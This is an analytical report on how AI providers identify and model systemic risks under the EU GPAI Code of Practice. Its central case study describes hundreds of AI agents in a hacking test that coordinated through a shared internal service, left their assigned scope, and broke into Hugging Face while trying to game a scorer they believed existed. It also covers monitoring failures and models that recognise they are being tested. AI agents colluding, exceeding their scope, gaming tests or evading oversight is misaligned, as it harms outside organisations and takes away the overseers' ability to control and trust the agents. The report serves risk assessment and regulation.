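| Propensity | It tends to do it | Misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, power-seeking, colluding with other AI systems |
| Opportunity | Its setting lets it | Access to tools and computing power, scalability, interactions with other AI systems, weak infrastructure security |
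| Failure of oversight | Nobody stops it in time | Low level of human oversight, lack of transparency, capability to evade oversight |
| Harm | Something valuable is within reach | Access to critical infrastructure, control of physical systems, vulnerability of the environment |

The links depend on one another. A model that is good at finding software flaws can create its own opportunities, and a model that can detect when it is being tested makes the evidence about its propensities less reliable. A provider that multiplies five separately estimated probabilities will probably underestimate the overall probability, as with the linked steps in the ransomware model.

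Losing the ability to direct a model is enough to meet the Code's definition of loss of control, so the chain can end with a model that acts outside its limits but would still stop when told to.

### Rare acts at scale

Suppose a model commits one serious unsanctioned act per million runs, and customers start 10 million runs a day. The provider should expect 10 such acts a day. How many get through depends on monitoring (all figures invented):

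| Share of acts that monitoring stops | Acts missed per day | Acts missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | About 37 |
| 90% | 1 | 365 |
| 50% | 5 | 1,825 |

An act is stopped only if the monitor raises an alarm and staff intervene in time. If the monitor detects 99% of acts but staff intervene in time in only 90% of those cases, about 1.1 acts a day get through, roughly eleven times as many as the monitor's detection rate alone would imply.

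Testing before release cannot easily show that the rate is low enough. If evaluators run 3,000 tests and see no serious act, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.1%. This is because the chance of seeing no serious act at a true rate of p is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. At 10 million runs a day, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 serious acts a day, a thousand times more than in the example. The 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, so bounding the rate at one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests.

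A provider can do better by testing the situations most likely to cause trouble. Suppose the serious acts happen only on impossible tasks, which make up one task in 1,000. The rate on impossible tasks is then one in 1,000, and 3,000 tests on such tasks have a 95% chance of producing at least one serious act. This works only if someone has already thought of impossible tasks as a trigger, so there is good reason to write the scenarios before designing the tests.

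The arithmetic also treats each run as independent. An average of 10 acts a day could mean 10 unrelated mistakes every day, or 700 agents joining the same attack once every 70 days. The second pattern is easier to notice but much more dangerous, and it resembles what happened in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and intended to keep each agent isolated.

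METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents found they could leave one another messages through an internal service that supplied them with software. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in the days up to 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. An unreleased research model ran around 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

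Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as specified. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for a way to fool the supposed scorer, and attacked Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find out how it worked.

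METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for around 60%. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the motive of finding or stealing solutions. The accounts overlap, since most agents apparently wanted both, and in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

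The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, though one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because it thought the message was probably unwanted or manipulative. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

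These findings come from three researchers who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. That was far too little time to read the transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR reports that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that the researchers could not rule out deliberate deception. The scale of the incident is well supported because the researchers traced messages back to the agents that wrote them, but the counts of motives are less certain.

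### What a prior scenario would have needed

The capability link would have been easy to write, since OpenAI ran the test to measure hacking ability. Many scenarios would have gone wrong on propensity. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the agents wanted power or freedom for its own sake, but they were extremely persistent and helped one another. The break-in does not fit METR's sample loss-of-control scenarios well, since those concern AI that automates AI research and models that hide their abilities or aims. The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, but they seldom seemed interested in deceiving people.

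OpenAI had evidence of this propensity, although it gathered much of that evidence only afterwards. Its review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

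To cover opportunity, the scenario would have had to assume that isolation could fail through a shared service and that one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others. A model that treated each run separately would have missed this spread between agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

Most of the oversight failures came after monitoring had raised an alert. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised the alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the internal service as a message board, and decided they did not need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some flaws, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating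 again the next day. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

A scenario that covered all five links could have been quite short:

> During a hacking test with safeguards off, thousands of agents work for several days. Some keep trying tasks that cannot be solved. They find a shared internal service, use it to exchange discoveries and reach the internet. Hundreds of them attack an outside company that they think holds useful information. A monitoring tool detects early signs, but staff treat them as a technical fault and let the test continue. The company loses private data and has to rebuild some of its systems.

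By the end of June, milder versions of almost every step in this scenario had already happened at OpenAI. Agents had exchanged messages, reached the internet and used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May. Hindsight makes the scenario easier to write, but a provider that based scenarios on its near misses could have written a similar one beforehand with little guesswork.

The scenario would also have suggested better measurements. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. Propensity therefore depends on the setting, and a provider that measured it only in the product would badly underestimate the risk in its own laboratories, which the Act also covers.

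OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The earlier alert would not have helped much if staff had responded as they did in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### When the model suspects a test

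Estimates of propensity depend on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere, but models can often detect when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Chaudhary and colleagues which found that larger models are better at detecting this.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to measure whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Evaluators can count how often the model mentions a test without prompting, or they can ask it to tell test records from records of real use. The first method misses suspicions that the model does not write down. The second shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it considers the question while working. Some suspicion is probably unavoidable, because many of the dangerous situations that evaluators want to study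 arise only in high-stakes jobs that nobody yet gives to models. A well-informed model therefore has good reason to doubt that such a job is real.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. The model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI with Apollo Research, and separately by Anthropic, in which models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of the test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' stated awareness of being tested has little effect on their behaviour.

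These results may be compatible, because what a model writes about a test is different from what it has recognised internally. The same paper cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

The disagreement makes a large difference to the risk estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the model suspects it is being tested in 90% of the 3,000 clean runs from the earlier example. If suspicion does not affect its behaviour, all 3,000 runs count and the upper bound stays at 0.1%. If the model always behaves well when suspicious, only the other 300 runs count, and the bound rises to about 1%, or 100,000 acts a day. A provider that does not know which is true should report both figures.

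*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model behaves as intended, for a frontier model because its outputs so often stated that it was being tested. A signatory has better options than an outside evaluator because it can inspect the model's internal activity and compare test results with records of real use. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, so a signatory would have trouble defending a clean result if it ignored signs that the model may have recognised the test.

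A model that recognises a test can still do real damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised that they were in an evaluation.

### What standard benchmarks measure

A provider cannot get the missing numbers from the best-known public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* examined 194,955 questions from six of them, including MMLU (a large collection of exam questions) and BBQ (a test for social bias). An AI model sorted the questions by the capabilities and propensities they test. In an earlier check on 597 questions, its labels agreed well with experts' labels, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

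The study used 13 capabilities and nine propensities, while the final Code lists 14 and ten. The study leaves out capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights, and treats misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as one propensity.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
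| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Power-seeking and resisting changes to goals | 15 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading oversight, self-replication, automating AI research, collusion or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

The researchers then grouped these categories under the four specified risks. Loss of control accounts for 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, and even that figure overstates how well the benchmarks cover it. Of the 844, 813 concern misalignment and 31 concern other categories. Most of the misalignment questions test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams, but a model that can explain those theories could still break into another company's systems.

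The much higher figure for harmful manipulation, 88.2%, comes almost entirely from counting hallucination and bias as parts of the risk. Questions directly about manipulation, persuasion or deception make up about 0.3% of the total. A provider that cited the 88.2% figure would be using a test of factual accuracy as evidence about manipulation.

The study shows that a provider can learn almost nothing about loss of control from a high score on standard benchmarks. It does not show that developers fail to test for the capabilities involved, because all six benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and the researchers left out tests of agents and coding, which are a more natural way to study autonomy.

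### Manipulation as reach, effect and persistence

A simple model of manipulation multiplies the number of people the AI model reaches, the share of them who change their minds, and the share of those changes that last long enough to matter. The Code's list of systemic risk sources covers the first factor through the number of users, and the second through the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive and the tendency to use it harmfully. No source on the list directly concerns the third factor, and the closest is the vulnerability of the social environment.

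Experiments give some idea of how much AI persuasion changes people's views and how long the changes last. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump.

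*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

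The effects of AI persuasion can also last longer. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, with no sign of fading after two months. This use was beneficial, but a provider cannot assume that persuasion lasts only when it moves people towards true beliefs.

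All of these experiments used models that are now well behind the frontier, so current effects could be larger. But the effect per person reached could be smaller in ordinary life, because the participants had agreed to take part and paid attention, while people often ignore the political messages they come across.

With invented figures, the model might look like this:

| Case | People reached | Change their vote at first | Still changed on election day | Changed votes |
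|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone secretly tilts a popular chatbot | 10 million | 1% | 40% | 40,000 |
| A campaign uses AI to run fake accounts | 200,000 | 5% | 40% | 4,000 |
| A companion app repeats its message every day | 1 million | 2% | 90% | 18,000 |

The chatbot does the most damage even though it has the weakest effect on each person. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the main rival changes the margin by two votes, so 40,000 switches change it by 80,000. That would reverse an election the rival would otherwise have lost by 50,000, although only 1 in 100 users changed their vote.

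A shift of four points on a 100-point scale changes a person's vote only if they were already within four points of switching. The provider therefore can't assume that 4% of people change their vote, and also needs to know how many voters are that close. If rival campaigns use the same model to push people in opposite directions, much of the effect on the result cancels out, whereas a bias in the model itself pushes everyone the same way.

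An effect this small is very hard to detect in an experiment. If about half of people support a policy, an experiment needs roughly 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point at the usual standard of significance. With 1,600 in each group, it can reliably detect only a change of about five points. A finding of "no significant effect" in the smaller experiment is therefore compatible with the tilted chatbot in the table. Finding zero serious acts in 3,000 tests has the same limitation. Both results are reassuring about one person or one run, but the total effect could still be large across a provider's millions of users and runs.

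Repetition can make a small effect larger. Suppose each monthly conversation moves a person by one point, 40% of any shift survives to the next month, and the effects add up. The total, measured just after each conversation, levels off at about 1.7 points. If 90% survives, the total climbs towards 10 points. A provider with a companion app should therefore measure persistence over months of use, since a single conversation gives little evidence of it.

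The formula does not work for the Code's other group of targets, high-stakes decision-makers. If a model misleads a single central banker or defence minister, reach is one and an average effect is meaningless. The provider needs to know what that person can decide alone, who would check the advice and whether the checkers use the same model. An event tree suits these questions better, with a separate branch for each check that might fail.

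## Reporting the work and checking whether it was done

The Code requires providers to describe their risk modelling in a Model Report for the AI Office, keep further records that the Office can ask to see, and in some cases publish a summary.

### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.3, in Zacherl's copy, asks for the results of risk identification and analysis, and for any information relevant to understanding them. Four of the listed items concern the early steps:

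- how the provider looked for risks beyond the four specified ones
- its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products
- the results of its risk modelling
- the systemic risks themselves, with a justification that includes estimates of probability and severity

The provider must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can use the samples to check, for instance, whether the answers the provider counted as refusals really withheld the dangerous part.

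The better reading is that the scenarios belong in the report, although the list does not expressly include them. Writing them is part of identification under Commitment 2, so they are among its results. The glossary also says that "including" introduces a minimum, not a complete list. If providers could leave the scenarios out, one could report that its model adds €140 million a year to ransomware damage without saying which attackers or victims it had in mind. Few readers could understand the modelling without the scenarios.

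The Office normally receives the unredacted report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the provider must send an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but this report can omit the material in Measure 7.3. The Office may therefore have the provider's conclusion without the modelling behind it for about three weeks while customers are already using the model.

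### Records and the public summary

Measure 10.1 covers what the provider keeps in its own files, and Measure 10.2 covers what it publishes.

| Material | Model Report | Records for the Office on request | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for candidate risks | Description of the process | Key decisions | Nothing specific |
| Scenarios | Not expressly listed | Key decisions | Nothing specific |
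| Risk modelling | Results | Reasons for choosing the method | High-level results |
| Risk estimates | Estimates with a justification | Reasons for choosing the method | High-level results |

The provider does not have to keep its records of key decisions in one place and may compile them when the Office asks. This saves paperwork but makes it easier to write a tidy account afterwards. A reviewer should therefore ask for the original files with their dates and earlier versions. These could show, for example, that staff first saved a scenario a week after the release, too late for it to have shaped the pre-release tests.

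The provider has to keep documents on the model's design, its integration into products, its evaluations and its safety mitigations for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. It is unclear whether this rule also applies to the records of key decisions, because the measure mentions them only after stating it. A careful provider would keep both, since a dispute about a scenario could easily arise years later.

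Providers have to tell the public much less. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken a safeguard. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model.

### What reopens the work

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. The Code gives five examples of such grounds, which could arise in the hospital ransomware case as follows:

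| Ground for an update | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider named in advance has occurred | Someone publishes a reliable way round the safeguards |
| The model has changed | The provider gives it a tool for scanning networks |
| Its use has changed | A company builds it into software that manages hospital networks |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one | A rival's agent gets into a hospital supplier before staff stop it |
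| New developments cast doubt on the assessment | Researchers find that better software around the model doubles its test scores |

If the provider makes the change, it must complete the new assessment before releasing it. For other events, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time". Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why, so a reviewer can compare versions and see whether an incident changed a scenario or was only described in the report.

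Post-market monitoring, which Measure 3.5 requires once a model is on sale, will reveal many of these events. The Code's examples include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. A provider that runs its own products must also monitor the model inside them.

Monitoring is most useful when the provider can use it to correct a number in the risk model. In the worked example, safeguards kept 35 of 50 criminal groups from getting useful help, leaving an uplift of €42 million a year. If account records later suggest that the safeguards stop only 25 groups, the estimated uplift rises to €70 million a year, and the provider has to reconsider whether its case still holds.

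The provider also has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, that version's written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Models that are similarly safe or safer are exempt. For other models, outsiders can test some of the provider's parameters themselves.

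### Ten questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can learn more by following one risk through a whole assessment than by skimming every risk. In the hospital case, the evidence might be the NCSC's November 2026 warning about a rise in AI-assisted attacks. That warning supports a scenario in which a gang runs hundreds of agents at once, and the scenario supports raising one parameter, the number of campaigns per group, from four to eight a year.

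With safeguards in place, the uplift is €12 million a year at four campaigns and €42 million at eight. If the provider's limit is €30 million (these figures are all invented), whether the risk is acceptable depends on the NCSC's warning. The reviewer can then ask what would change if the warning had never appeared. If nothing would, the provider cited the warning but did not use it.

| Question | Sign of a pass | Sign of a failure |
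|---|---|---|
| 1. Where did the evidence on hospital attacks come from? | Dated outside sources, some from the past three months | Only the company's own papers and tests |
| 2. Which risks did staff consider and reject? | Each entry gives the condition that the risk did not meet | The list has four risks and no rejected candidates |
| 3. Does the scenario identify attackers, steps, victims and scale? | Two testers would design similar tests from it | It fits both one phishing email and a national outage |
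| 4. Do the scenario's steps appear in the risk model? | Entry through a supplier has its own branch | One box says "attack succeeds" |
| 5. Where does each important parameter come from? | "Eight campaigns: five experts, range 4 to 16, November 2026" | A number without a source |
| 6. Do the tests measure what the parameter describes? | Staff explain how the test network differs from a hospital | Staff enter a benchmark score as the chance of a successful attack |
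| 7. Which steps could fail together? | The model links steps that depend on the same hacking skill | Staff multiply the probabilities without comment |
| 8. What happens if an uncertain parameter doubles? | Staff report whether the decision would change | The report gives one figure and no range |
| 9. Does the conclusion follow from the estimate? | Staff set the limit first and left a safety margin | The limit moved after the result came in |
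| 10. What would reopen the case? | A specific event, and a named person who watches for it | "Significant new information" |

Adding up the passes would be a mistake, because each step depends on the ones before it. An assessment that fails only question 5 passes the other nine, but its conclusion still depends on an invented number. Failing question 2 weakens the hospital case less, but it casts doubt on whether the provider has found its other risks.

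The reviewer should not be the person who wrote the scenarios or who wants to launch the model. The Code accepts, for example, assigning the monitoring of risk management to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, has a detailed checklist for dividing such responsibilities. It covers who is responsible for a risk, so a reviewer needs other questions to judge whether a scenario or parameter is sound.

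### The AI Office's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly turnover. The regulation reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* took effect on 10 August and sets out how providers must give the Commission technical access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

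The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know:

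- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety advice from outside
- how they monitor a model's use after release

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some providers had received no such request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

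These topics don't include risk identification, scenarios or modelling. The questions on Article 55 may have covered them, since that article contains the duty to assess systemic risks. But the Office's stated priorities in August were security, outside testing and monitoring, which are easier to check than the quality of a scenario.

*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after AI systems attacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the Office found insufficient.

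In November, the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The last question is the closest the public record comes to the checklist above. A good answer would show the old scenario, the new one, and the test or safeguard that changed as a result.

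No formal investigation had begun by 6 December. A Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

### Whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models

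The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, adds that the Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties on assessment, testing and incident reporting start only with release, and an unreleased research model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

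The Commission could point out that Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and that this would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Stanciuc. The companies could answer that Article 55 applies only to something that already meets the definition of a model.

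The Commission also replies that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The research exclusion is much harder to apply to that model.

The dispute has less effect on risk identification than on fines. Even if the Act does not cover the tests, a provider must assess the model before releasing it, and Measure 2.1 requires that assessment to take into account relevant information about the model, which includes a break-in during testing. A provider that left the break-in out could therefore fail Measure 2.1 even if it successfully argued that the Act did not cover the test.

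### The Office's own risk models

The AI Office can test a model itself, but it can't learn from a test whether a provider's risk model uses the right number of criminal groups. To question parameters like that, the Office needs its own evidence and risk models.

Checking the work also requires staff. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, which argues that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

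The Commission has hired contractors through a tender worth about €9 million. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Four match the specified risks, a fifth covers sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a technology, and the sixth provides software for testing AI agents.

For each of the five risk lots, contractors hold workshops with the Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They also build tests that stay private to the Commission, so developers cannot train their models on the questions. In addition, they fit existing public tests into the risk model, write a reporting template, and brief the Office on new models and incidents.

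FAR.AI won the CBRN lot, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI will also test models for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor. The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the Office prepare the Code. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists its partners, who include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Neither winner named the leaders of the other four lots.

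The sociotechnical work began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, and FAR.AI's contract lasts three years. Both winners have described their plans, but as of early December 2026 neither appears to have published a risk model, scenario or threshold from this work. They may have delivered some to the Office privately.

The sociotechnical lot matters for the dispute over fundamental rights because the Office is paying for scenarios about risks that providers can currently leave off their lists. If the Office shares these scenarios with signatories, a provider could still reject such a risk under Measure 2.1, but would have to explain why the scenario does not apply to its model.

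The Office's scenarios could also lead providers to do less analysis of their own. A provider that copies them will pass an easy check while missing risks specific to its own products, so the Office should ask each provider what it added to them.

### Why biological risk assessments cannot be compared

Even honest and careful reports are of limited use to a regulator if they measure different things. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

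The reported effect of a model depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with only the internet, 16% with last year's model and 20% with the new one. One provider compares the new model with the internet alone and reports that it doubles the success rate. Another provider, with identical results, compares the new model with last year's and reports a 25% increase. Both reports are accurate, but an official who saw only the headline figures would think the first provider's model was far more dangerous.

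GovAI also says that evaluations have mostly covered ordinary public release, and have less consistently covered settings such as trusted access programmes, in which vetted users may get biological help that the public version refuses. A scenario for such a programme might involve a stolen account at an approved laboratory, which a test of the public product would miss. GovAI adds that regulators see little of how providers monitor biological risks, pass worrying findings to senior staff and respond to them.

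The report makes nine recommendations, of which five are priorities. Providers should:

- evaluate the risks of trusted access
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release
- report how well safeguards perform and how well they withstand biological misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report uplift in a standard format

The standard format would do the most to make results comparable. At a minimum, providers would need to report who took part, which tools the comparison group had, which version of the model the other group used, how long participants worked and what counted as success. With those details, an official could recalculate both providers' results against the same baseline.

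A fixed format could keep providers using today's methods after better ones appear, even though the Code requires the state of the art. A short common section, followed by any newer tests the provider prefers, would avoid most of this risk. Some of GovAI's recommendations depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised Code, but providers could agree on a shared baseline without waiting for either. An obvious place for it is the reporting template due under the CBRN contract, on which GovAI is a subcontractor.

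## How the identification duties changed from first draft to final text

The Code went through three rewrites in eight months. The European Commission published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

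The chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups wrote the drafts. They received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They held separate workshops for providers, met national officials, and presented their work to a European Parliament working group on 11 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

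It is hard to trace who asked for which changes because the AI Office's survey form for the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), promised to keep responses confidential. Respondents had two weeks to reply and 500 characters (about 80 words) for each answer about systemic risk, compared with 2,000 characters for transparency and copyright. Those who wanted to defend a risk's place on the list could also attach documents.

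The best evidence of the chairs' motives is a set of notes explaining their changes to the second and third drafts. In these notes, the chairs usually credit "stakeholders" without naming any. The final text has no such notes. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the chairs refer to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but do not link them to particular measures. The reasons for changes made after March 2025 must therefore mostly be inferred.

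| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risks | Six that signatories "will treat" as systemic | Automated AI research becomes a capability; discrimination stays | Four "selected types" | The same four, now "specified systemic risks" |
| Finding other risks | "may consider additional risks" | "significant flexibility to identify additional risks" | "shall additionally select" those it can reasonably foresee | "will identify" them, starting by "compiling a list" |
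| Scenarios | None, only "pathways" to each risk | No separate duty; "harmful scenarios" are one way to define risk tiers | "at least one" for each risk | "appropriate", including in number and detail |
| Model-independent information | "will collect model-agnostic evidence" where applicable | "best available information", with a performance indicator | "shall gather", by the "most appropriate methods" | "will gather", and use it to identify risks too |
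| Modelling | "robust" methodologies | "rigorous techniques" | "appropriate methods", with modelling as an option | "at least state-of-the-art" methods |

### How two risks left the mandatory list

The six risks in the first draft were cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

Automated AI research was the first risk to be dropped. The second draft instead treated it as one of the capabilities that a provider had to consider as a possible source of risk. The chairs explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", which is probably why they made the change, although their note did not mention AI research. In March the drafters added the topic to the definition of loss of control, and the final definition still covers models that create or improve other AI systems by themselves.

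A signatory therefore has to consider AI research as a route to losing control. The first draft was broader, warning that automation could "greatly increase the pace of AI development". The fixed list no longer clearly covers a case where research speeds up enormously but people can still direct and shut down every model.

Large-scale discrimination stayed on the mandatory list for one draft longer. In the December draft, the optional risks to fundamental rights included privacy infringements, surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. The third draft, in March, added "risk to non-discrimination" to the optional risks and no longer listed discrimination among the mandatory ones.

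The chairs gave two reasons for the shorter list, without mentioning discrimination by name. They wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they had found that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt better with some serious risks. Providers may have pressed for the same change. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) pointed out in December that the first draft introduced obligations not included in the Act. That is an obvious objection for a provider to raise, but a law firm's description of the draft does not show what any provider asked for.

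The drafters also rewrote the definitions of the risks they kept. In the third draft, loss of control concerned "autonomous" models and consequences such as large-scale threats to safety or security. The final definition drops both conditions and covers any case in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Under the third draft, manipulation required that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The final definition also covers distorted beliefs, but it no longer mentions large-scale fraud, which the third draft expressly included. A provider that finds evidence of mass fraud therefore has to decide whether it counts as manipulation or belongs on the open route.

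### From an option to a compulsory search

Under the first draft, a provider could stop after the six listed risks, because considering others was optional ("may"). The third draft made it a duty, but only where the provider could reasonably foresee that its model would pose another systemic risk. A provider that had made little effort to look for other risks could therefore say that it foresaw none.

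The chairs explained that stakeholders had asked for a clearer scope and process, and said they had tried to keep the process "practical and feasible". They described the other risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess". Critics who called these risks optional could quote that description, but the measure itself was stricter because it used "shall".

The final text removes the condition about foreseeability, so every signatory has to search for other risks. It also adds concentration of power and public mental health to the examples that signatories must draw on. It adds capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights to the sources of risk. It also makes misalignment with human values a separate propensity, with disregard for fundamental rights as its example.

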